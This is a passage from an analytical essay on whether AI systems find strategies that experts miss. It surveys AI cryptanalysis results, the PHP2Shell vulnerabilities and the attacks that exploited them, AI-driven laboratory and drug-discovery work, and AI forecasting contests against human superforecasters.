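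The attack uses a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would allow an attack, but they had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's structure. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One rejected the key idea too early as infeasible, while another kept going and found a way to use it. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

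For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had thought. That removes much of HAWK's appeal, since its main advantage was efficiency.

In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green judges that HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard and very likely no longer does. He also stresses that the attack applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. By that account, the attack was a surprising strategy of a known kind.

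Mythos Preview's other main result was to make the best attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. AES is the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. The version that the model worked on normally scrambles its input in ten rounds, and the weakened one uses seven. Cryptographers study weakened versions to learn how strong the full one is.

Its early runs had ended with messages that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher had to tell it several times to look for new ideas and not to change the target. Language models learn from human writing, so they may start with the same low estimates of success as human experts. In AlphaZero's training, random noise made the search try moves with very low prior probabilities. Here a person had to do something similar through repeated prompts.

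The two results cost about the same to produce, but the AES result was much harder to check. HAWK's smallest version is weak enough that the attack can run from start to finish in a few hours, so anyone can see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack needs about 2^89 operations, which would take around 20 million years at a trillion a second. The model found it in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking it before they were satisfied that it was correct. Green doubts that the full speedup would appear in practice, since nobody can run the attack. He finds models better at producing results that look real than results that are real, so a field with no easy way to check results could build up a large backlog of plausible claims.

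Anthropic later used the model to attack 13 of the 24 rounds of another cipher, LEA. The best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic is much more confident about this attack than about the AES one because it can choose a random key and watch the attack recover it.

The model made smaller improvements, of less than a factor of ten, to attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and on the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, which turn data into short fingerprints. Anthropic describes the HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it had found, so they show the model's best results rather than its typical ones.

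### The PHP flaws

The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run commands on somebody else's server. Security companies named the flaws PHP2Shell. In *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI calls them one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory and says that frontier AI found them before attackers did.

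The flaws were not entirely new to people. Calif, a security firm, discovered them with OpenAI and the company Wiz, and its *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) begins their history with a related flaw from 2004. One of the two had also come up in a 2024 audit of PHP. According to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026), the developers knew of no way to use that flaw to take over a server and worried that a fix would break other software. Work on the fix stalled for months, until a review by AI companies in August 2026 showed how urgent it was. As with the chains of low-severity flaws, experts had underestimated a flaw they already knew about.

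*The wrong crash* (Bergmann, 2026) describes how a programmer then wrote down what the two flaws had in common as a rule that a program could test. Two weeks after the repairs came out, a test run crashed in an unexpected place, and the rule identified the cause as a third critical flaw, rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Once somebody has recognised a kind of mistake, finding more examples can become almost mechanical.

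The flaws were harder to exploit on live servers than many people had feared. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any succeed. Germany's cybersecurity agency called the flaws more complicated to exploit than expected, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

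Four days later there were still no reports of mass exploitation. One researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, but he had deliberately configured them to favour the attacker. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* quotes the security executive Denis Calderone, who distinguishes between many attempted attacks, an exploit that works on one server, and an exploit that works across many configurations. Only the third would have caused the disaster people expected.

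Reports of successful attacks were lacking partly because the attacks took time to discover. On 29 October, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) covered an investigation by the security company Dream, which had found 24 compromised firewalls (devices that control what enters a network). Most of the attacks had taken place on 23 and 24 October, before experts said they knew of no successful ones. Experts can also link an attack to a flaw too soon. Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the statement because it couldn't confirm the connection.

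Dream's account shows how the attackers dealt with unknown configurations. They found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet and narrowed these by location and software version to 240 that suited their exploit. They broke into 24 (10%) of them. The PHP flaws did not give them full control of these firewalls, so they added a second exploit. They concentrated on two firewalls that appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government, and one of the two crashed and never came back online.

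The attackers could choose their targets, so they did not need an exploit that worked everywhere. They also had many chances, since the owner of one firewall doesn't necessarily learn about a failed attack on another. Differences in configuration may not provide much protection for long. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased exploit that works on ordinary servers with their usual protections switched on.

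It is less clear how much AI contributed to the break-ins. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, calls the campaign AI-enabled, and Dream found traces of Anthropic's coding tool and two Chinese AI models. The attackers could have used these tools to write the exploit or only for routine work. Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese group, which seems to have chosen the targets itself.

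A case from May 2026 links AI more directly to an attack. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* recounts Google's report that criminals had used a language model to find an unknown flaw in a widely used tool for managing websites. They also had an AI-generated script for getting around two-factor authentication, the extra check that many sites add to a password. In California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*, Google's chief threat analyst calls the case "the tip of the iceberg". Google has kept most details secret, so outsiders can't judge how much skill the criminals had to supply themselves.

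### The three claims in cyber and beyond

In cyber, experts have almost certainly missed better strategies. Reviewers studied HAWK for two years without finding the attack on it, and PHP's developers underestimated a flaw they had known about for two years. But the room for improvement varies a lot, as the single minor flaw found in curl suggests. Nearly everything the machines found was of a known kind or combined known parts. Defenders who prepared only for familiar kinds of attack would still have been ready for most of it, if they could act fast enough.

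The evidence that machines can find these strategies is also strong, at least where they can run a program or test a key, but it is weaker where checking is slow, as with AES.

Whether the strategies work in the world depends on how closely the target matches the copy. An attack on an algorithm's mathematics carries over almost automatically, like a winning move in Go, but an attack on a server may fail because of a setting the attacker didn't know about. The break-ins at the 24 firewalls show that attacks can work on real systems despite such unknowns, though in that case people were in charge and the targets were carefully chosen.

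Software can be tested by running a copy and looking for a crash, but negotiation can't, so the cyber results change the earlier estimates only slightly. The probability that experts have missed better ways to negotiate stays at about 89%, because the cyber results mostly repeat what Go had already shown. Suppose the cyber discoveries had a 95% chance of happening if machines can find better negotiating strategies and an 85% chance if they can't. The probability that machines can find such strategies then rises from about 70% to 72%.

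In one respect, the live attacks are slightly stronger evidence for the third claim than the plasma or drone experiments, because the targets belonged to people trying to keep attackers out. But people ran the attacks and AI's part is uncertain, so a likelihood ratio of 1.1 seems generous enough. It raises the probability from about 54% to 56%. The attackers could also fail at 216 of the 240 firewalls on their list and still succeed, while peace negotiators have only one set of talks.

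## Laboratory science, where feedback is slow and costly

A security researcher can test an attack thousands of times in a morning, but a biologist who wants to know whether a drug kills cancer cells has to grow the cells, treat them and wait. Better reasoning can't make the cells grow faster. Laboratory science is therefore a fairer test of what machines can discover when each result takes days or years and costs a lot of money.

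### How many experiments a laboratory can run

Suppose a well-equipped laboratory runs 100 experiments in parallel and each takes a week. It completes 5,200 a year. AlphaZero played that many training games of chess in less than four seconds. The laboratory would need about 8,500 years to run as many experiments as AlphaZero played games, 44 million, and at $1,000 per experiment they would cost $44 billion.

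Although laboratory feedback is slow and costly, one experiment can return more information than one game. A chess game gives AlphaZero only a win, a loss or a draw, while a single experiment can measure the activity of thousands of genes. But someone still has to work out what those measurements mean, and the next experiment may depend on the answer.

### Experiments that have to wait for each other

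Suppose a chemical process has ten stages, with 100 possible settings for each, and a chemist can't tell whether a setting is right until all the earlier stages are right. Each experiment takes a week. With 100 experiments in parallel, she can try every setting for one stage each week and finish in ten weeks. Running one experiment at a time, she would need almost ten years on average.

Extra equipment soon stops helping much. To settle two stages in one week, she has to try every pair of settings, which takes 10,000 experiments. If each stage has b possible settings, N parallel experiments can settle

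d = log N / log b

stages a week, rounded down.

| Experiments in parallel | Stages settled per week | Weeks to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 4 |
| 100,000,000 | 4 | 3 |

Better guesses reduce the number of experiments needed. If the chemist knows enough to rule out 90 of the 100 settings at every stage, her original 100 experiments settle two stages a week and she finishes in five weeks. This saves as much time as a hundredfold increase in equipment. An AI system could also help by ruling out settings, and much of the disagreement about AI and science is over how many it can rule out.

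### The argument over speed limits

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve at important practical tasks. Their main example is the self-driving car, whose development resembled self-play. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. This loop took more than two decades, compared with hours for AlphaZero, because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of driving. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* makes the same comparison with the car company Waymo, which had to evaluate each stage in painstaking field trials.

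Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug testing to economic policy. They think societies probably won't let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly, and shouldn't.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It concludes that fast learning is possible in the real world, and that self-driving cars were slow to develop because they learned too little from each hour on the road. The group expects this *data efficiency* to improve and sees no reason for it to stop at the human level.

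Chess offers some support for this reply. Even a very busy professional plays less than half a percent as many games in a career as AlphaZero used. A teenager does benefit from sixteen or more years of watching things move and learning what pedestrians do, which the driving hours leave out. But a language model that has read much of what people have written also starts with a lot of knowledge.

In theory, choosing experiments better could greatly reduce the number needed. A yes-or-no experiment can at best halve the number of possibilities, so finding the right one among a million takes at least 20 experiments. Testing the possibilities one at a time takes about 500,000 on average. But few real experiments split the possibilities so evenly. A biologist, for example, can't put half a million drugs in one dish to see whether the right one is among them.

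Data efficiency also helps much less with proving that something works. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death, however quickly the cars learned to drive. A thousand cars that each cover 200 miles a day would take about four years. Ten thousand cars would take five months, but a city might not allow that many until it has seen the evidence. If minor crashes predict deaths well, the company can get an answer sooner by counting those instead, because they are much more common.

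The AI Futures Project treats knowledge of society as a skill like any other. It points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and that an efficient enough system might learn a lot about people from them. But a record of a conversation doesn't show how the person would have reacted to a different reply, so researchers run experiments to find that out.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a position between the two sides in an essay of October 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his proposal to think about "the marginal returns to intelligence". An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow may gain little from more ideas. Amodei listed five factors that can limit the returns:

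- the speed of the outside world, including how fast cells and animals grow;
- the need for data;
- intrinsic complexity, which makes some systems too chaotic to predict;
- constraints from humans, such as laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

He expected these factors to limit AI heavily at first. Over time, he argued, intelligence makes it possible to get around some of them, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals, but never the laws of physics. The economist Tyler Cowen puts more weight on human imperfections and on current institutions and laws.

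### Protein structures and old experiments

AlphaFold didn't need new experiments because it learned from 170,000 protein structures that biologists had already measured. The imaginary laboratory above would need 33 years to produce that many, even if each took only a week. DeepMind could score a prediction by comparing it with the measured structure, almost as quickly as a program scores a game.

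Testing a model against old records can be badly misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. The CASP competition avoided this problem by testing AlphaFold on unpublished protein structures.

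AlphaFold's accuracy surprised experts and has held up. But the approach needs a large set of correct answers to the same kind of question, such as the roughly 170,000 known protein structures AlphaFold was trained on. Biologists have not measured the effects of that many drugs on a single disease in patients.

### A robot laboratory and its new materials

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced its own data. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the product with X-rays, which scatter in a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the lab's attempt to make 57 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so.

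For each compound the A-Lab tried to make, models trained on published chemistry proposed up to five recipes. If these yielded too little, another program used the results to plan new ones. The lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, and made 36 of the compounds, 30 with the initial recipes and six with recipes from the second program.

That program was quite data-efficient. It recorded which pairs of substances had reacted and skipped recipes that would lead to intermediate products it had already seen. This can rule out up to 80% of possible recipes without an experiment.

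The A-Lab was also limited by the actions its makers made available to it. Slow reactions caused 11 of its 17 clear failures. Chemists commonly deal with slow reactions by regrinding the sample or heating it more, but the program could do neither. When the researchers reground the samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more compounds.

The team had originally claimed more, with 41 successes out of 58 and what looked like dozens of new materials. Chemistry World (2024) reported that the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop had reanalysed the work and concluded that it contained no new materials. In many real crystals, atoms of different elements share the same positions at random, but the calculations behind the A-Lab's targets could handle only crystals in which every atom has a fixed place. According to Palgrave, two thirds of the predicted compounds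 were ordered versions of known disordered ones. He also compared the automated X-ray analysis to a complete beginner's work.

Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the project, answered that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand and reported the results in *Author Correction*. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes, found four inconclusive and removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

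The A-Lab could therefore make most of the compounds it tried, but its results are very weak evidence that AI finds materials experts have missed. Its automatic score for whether a compound was present was mostly right, but it had no reliable score for whether the compound was new. Chemists took far longer than the 17 days of experiments to settle whether the compounds were new.

### Systems that propose treatments

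Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) mentions Adam and Eve, laboratory robots that by 2008 were testing substances in yeast cells and deciding which to try next. Recent systems cover a much wider range of questions because language models can draw on the scientific literature.

Google's Co-Scientist takes a research question in ordinary language and proposes hypotheses. Some of its agents write ideas, others criticise them, and another sets them against each other in simulated debates. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) says this "tournament of ideas" draws on AlphaGo and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. An idea that wins a debate gains points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players.

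Unlike in Go, where the rules determine the winner, a language model picks the winner in Co-Scientist's tournament before anyone has done an experiment, so the ratings measure how convincing an idea is. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that the ratings rose with more computing time across 203 research goals, with no sign of levelling off on a harder set of 15. When human experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 of those goals, Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 or so that random rankings would give. The experts rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

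Experiments are a better test. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists chose five approved drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked suggestions. Three of the five slowed or killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The most potent, binimetinib, was already used to treat melanoma, and in an earlier trial it had done little for leukaemia patients who had received many treatments. Co-Scientist suggested trying it on newly diagnosed patients instead.

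The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one of them, a compound called KIRA6, worked. Scientists had already considered its biological target for this cancer, but not KIRA6 itself, and Co-Scientist rated its own idea as moderately novel. In one type of leukaemia cell, KIRA6 halved the number of living cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while the non-leukaemia comparison cells needed 180. Two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose that killed them would do even more damage to the comparison cells.

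Many chemicals kill cancer cells in a dish, so success rates of three in five and one in three are hard to judge without knowing how many randomly chosen drugs would have passed the same tests. The imaginary laboratory could also test all 2,300 drugs on Co-Scientist's list against one type of cell in 23 weeks without AI.

But the same list contains about 2.6 million pairs of drugs, which would take the laboratory more than 500 years to test. Co-Scientist proposed seven combinations of two or three drugs. The drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects in one type of leukaemia cell, but some weakened each other's effects in another. Seven is a small number, but good guesses could save the most time in choosing which combinations to test.

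For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, Co-Scientist suggested three biological targets and drugs that act on them. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced scarring in tiny lab-grown pieces of liver tissue without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, already had US approval as a cancer treatment.

Co-Scientist's most striking result concerns how genes for antibiotic resistance spread. Certain pieces of DNA travel between bacteria inside virus-like shells, and researchers wanted to know how the same pieces reached so many species. Co-Scientist took two days to produce its top hypothesis, which was that the shells attach to tails from different viruses and so can enter different bacteria. A research team had already reached the same conclusion through experiments but had not yet published it. Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*,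 puts the human effort at a decade.

The difference between two days and a decade exaggerates how much time Co-Scientist saved. The human team had to find an answerable question worth asking, think of the explanation, and run the experiments that showed it was true. Still, the hypothesis was right, and Co-Scientist could not have copied it from a published paper.

The nonprofit FutureHouse built Robin, a system that learns from laboratory results between rounds. Robin looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that a compound from the first round led Robin to propose measuring gene activity in the treated cells. The measurements showed that the compound had increased the activity of a gene involved in removing fats. Robin used this result to suggest more drugs,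 including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma but which nobody had linked to this disease. Ripasudil helped cells from the back of the eye clear waste. *Put the Lab in the Loop* notes that the researchers had not tested it on patients.

Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) called both systems' hypotheses "largely straightforward", since most have the form "this drug will work for that disease". The chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), found Co-Scientist promising. He liked the gene-transfer test best and wanted more tests with known answers, but considered the drug suggestions "more of a mixed bag".

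Neither system automates the whole research process. Robin can choose an experiment and analyse the data, but people do the lab work. Both teams want closer links to automated laboratories and better access to negative results, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished, so a system that learns from the literature may keep proposing ideas that others have tried without success.

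### From cells to patients

A drug that works in a dish still has to get through several stages of human trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | People | Time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2: signs that it works | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
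| 3: comparison with alternatives | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the shares of drugs that pass each phase gives an overall pass rate of only about 6% to 7%. Companies can test several drugs in parallel, but they can't safely give a new drug to 3,000 patients before they know what it does to 20. Including earlier research, developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

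Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib shows how much of this time AI can save. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is often fatal. AI methods helped to choose both the protein it targets, TNIK, and the molecule itself. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual time as three to five years. The saving is between 1.5 and 3.5 years, or 10% to 23% of a 15-year project. Even if this stage took no time, the project would still take at least ten years.

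Rentosertib then passed a safety trial in 78 healthy people and entered a phase 2a trial with 71 patients. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* gives an average loss of 20.3 millilitres for those on a placebo. Even a gain of about 80 millilitres is large enough to matter to a patient.

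This is a good result, but 71 patients spread over a placebo and several doses leave few in each group. If patients' results typically vary by 200 millilitres around the average, then by a standard rule of thumb a trial needs about 16 × (200/119)², or 45, patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 119 millilitres. A smarter drug designer wouldn't reduce the number of patients needed to detect a difference of this size, but a more precise way of measuring lung function would.

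Other AI drugs have done worse. One that Verge Genomics identified for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond an early trial. Bilodeau reports that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1 but that the advantage may not last. Even if every AI drug passed phase 1, the share that passed all three phases would rise only from about 6–7% to 8–10%. Doubling the success rate in phase 2 would raise it to 12–14%. But success in phase 2 depends much more on whether scientists have understood the disease, and they have far less data on diseases than on the chemistry of drug molecules.

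By October 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts, because its discoverers combined machine learning with conventional physics simulations. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) judge in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that rhetoric is no substitute for results.

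Experts without AI also find the results of late-stage trials hard to predict. The head of Novartis expected its muscular dystrophy drug del-desiran to sell $5 billion a year at its peak. In 2026 the drug missed its goal in a late-stage trial, and the company lost $30 billion in market value. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes an attempt to avoid such failures by simulating trials before running them on people. If the simulations predict real patients' responses well, companies could abandon bad drugs years earlier, which is the kind of workaround Amodei had in mind. But the simulations will be least reliable for drugs that work in an unfamiliar way, because there are few past patients to learn from.

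### Surprising ideas and confirmed results

A case is evidence for surprising strategies only if the idea surprised experts and was later confirmed. Few of these cases come close to meeting both conditions.

| AI result | Did the idea surprise experts? | Strongest test it has passed |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab's compounds | Many were versions of known materials | X-ray analysis, checked by people |
| Binimetinib for leukaemia | No, doctors had already tried it | Cells in a dish |
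| KIRA6 for leukaemia | Moderately | Cells in a dish, with mixed results |
| Ripasudil for macular degeneration | Somewhat, as a new use for an eye drug | Cells in a dish |
| How resistance genes spread | Probably, but experts found it first | Experiments by the human team |
| Rentosertib for lung fibrosis | The target was new for this disease | A trial with 71 patients |

Rentosertib comes closest, because the idea behind it was new and it has passed a test in patients, though a small one. The gene-transfer hypothesis is better confirmed, but it doesn't meet the definition of a surprising strategy because a group of experts had already thought of it.

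These results are still useful evidence about negotiation, because the systems had to choose their ideas without a fast, exact score. Suppose results this good had a 90% chance of appearing by now if machines can find better negotiating strategies, and a 75% chance if they can't. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises the probability that they can from about 72% to 76%. Several ideas that were both strange and successful in patients would have raised it much more.

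The probability that such strategies would work when carried out stays at about 56%, because one promising small trial and one failed drug roughly cancel out. The lack of an approved AI drug hardly counts against the claim, since a drug that entered development in 2020 could easily still be in trials even if it works.

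## Forecasting and the limit on how far skill can go

Novartis's muscular dystrophy drug failed its late-stage trial. The company's scientists may have overlooked a warning in the earlier data that a better forecaster could have spotted. Or there may have been no warning, in which case no person or machine could have done better with what the company knew. In any open-world domain where experts are often wrong, it is similarly unclear whether better methods would help or the domain is just hard to predict.

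### Irreducible error and headroom

*Irreducible error* is the part of a prediction's error that no skill could remove with the information available. *Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance in a domain and the best possible performance. A surprising strategy can beat the experts only if there is headroom. Tic-tac-toe has none, so no opening, however unusual, can do better than a draw against a careful player.

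Forecasters often measure error with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose the available information justifies a probability of q, but a forecaster says p. Over many such events, the average Brier score is

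q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If q is 70% and the best human says 60%, the average score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. The first term is irreducible error and the second comes from the forecaster's lack of skill. The human looks unimpressive because this score is only slightly better than that from always saying 50%, but even a perfect forecaster would score 0.21, an improvement of just 0.01.

Nobody can observe q for a real election, because the election happens only once. The clearest way to show that there is room for improvement is to beat the best humans, as the programs did in chess and Go.

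The information available also depends on the forecaster. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that, for a question about an election in Ethiopia, an AI system from the forecasting company Preseen read results that the election board had published in Amharic. A person who can't read Amharic and has only an hour would have had to guess. A machine can therefore reduce some errors that are irreducible for a busy person with the same internet access.

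### A prediction about human limits

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI could quickly surpass the best chess players because human limitations matter so much in chess, but that few real-world cognitive tasks are like this. In many other tasks, including forecasting and persuasion, they expect irreducible error to be high and humans to be already close to the best possible performance. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools.

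The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It argues that evolution did not select people for forecasting accuracy, and that people have repeatedly improved on the best forecasting of their time. Around 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study forecasting with formal statistics, and he identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better than anyone before them. Around 2015 the website Metaculus developed better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Someone estimating the limit in 1980 would have placed it at the level of professional pundits, and in 2010 at the level of individual superforecasters.

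This history shows that it is easy to set the limit too low, but it doesn't show how much room is left. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't require human forecasters to be exactly at the limit. In the example above, the human was wrong by ten percentage points, yet correcting that would remove less than 5% of the total error. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that forecasting may not have much room left for improvement.

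### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench is an ongoing test in which AI models give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have memorised the answers. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

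*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which made the test, reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

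Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had answered a single set of questions in July 2024, mostly working alone, while developers had kept improving the AI systems and entering new ones. Superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and revise them as news comes in, and they do better in teams than alone. The company also pointed out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data.

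These are fair objections, and the institute had acknowledged that the human forecasts were old. Because the two sides answered different questions, the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also raised the problem of copying. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price with each market question, and one model's forecasts correlated with these prices at 0.994. A system can therefore score well by repeating what human traders think.

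*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much forecasters improve on the market price. Of 527 entries with enough finished market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did reliably better after Dominus corrected for the number of entries tested. The comparison slightly favored the market, because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price forecasters were shown. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than copying it.

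ForecastBench also runs basic versions of its models with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse.

Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, came close to beating the market. On 57 finished questions, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market, so their error was 17% lower. Dominus calculates that luck alone would make about two entries look this good. But others had singled out these two before the analysis, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. Forecasts can probably be more accurate than market prices, and a few human forecasters may already be achieving part of that improvement.

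The test isn't very sensitive, though, because about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100. If a price of 3% is right, its average Brier score is 0.029, so even perfect foresight could lower the average by only that much.

An AI trader can skip such questions and bet only where the price looks wrong. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a company founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is good evidence that some prices were badly wrong, but weaker evidence about the best human forecasters, who can't check hundreds of small markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat these returns, because his AI had already taken the easy money.

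### Contests against live opponents

Metaculus avoids an outdated human baseline by holding new contests between AI bots and its Pro Forecasters, whom it chooses for their records on the site. In spring 2026, ten Pros had three days to answer each of 99 questions. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined these into a team forecast and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on other questions.

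For a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the bots give a probability of 45% to the outcome that happens and the Pros give it 50%, the bots score about −10.5. The table shows the average score for each contest, taken from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts that score into the typical difference between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome, treating every question as yes-or-no.

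| Contest | Bots' average score | Bots' probability compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The Pros' lead in the last two contests was too small to distinguish from luck. In the summer contest, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

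These Pros are skilled people working together on the same questions at the same time as the bots, which meets most of Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench. They are also the kind of team Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Good Judgment might still object that the Pros are not its superforecasters, a distinction it draws in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*.

Results in public tournaments are similar. Humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and a Preseen bot came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot was in the lead and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

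The bots seem to have caught up mainly by being thorough. De Neufville estimates that a model can do a week of his research and analysis in half an hour. It can work out how often similar events have happened instead of relying on intuition. Good human forecasters use the same methods when they have time, so this progress is not much evidence of surprising strategies.

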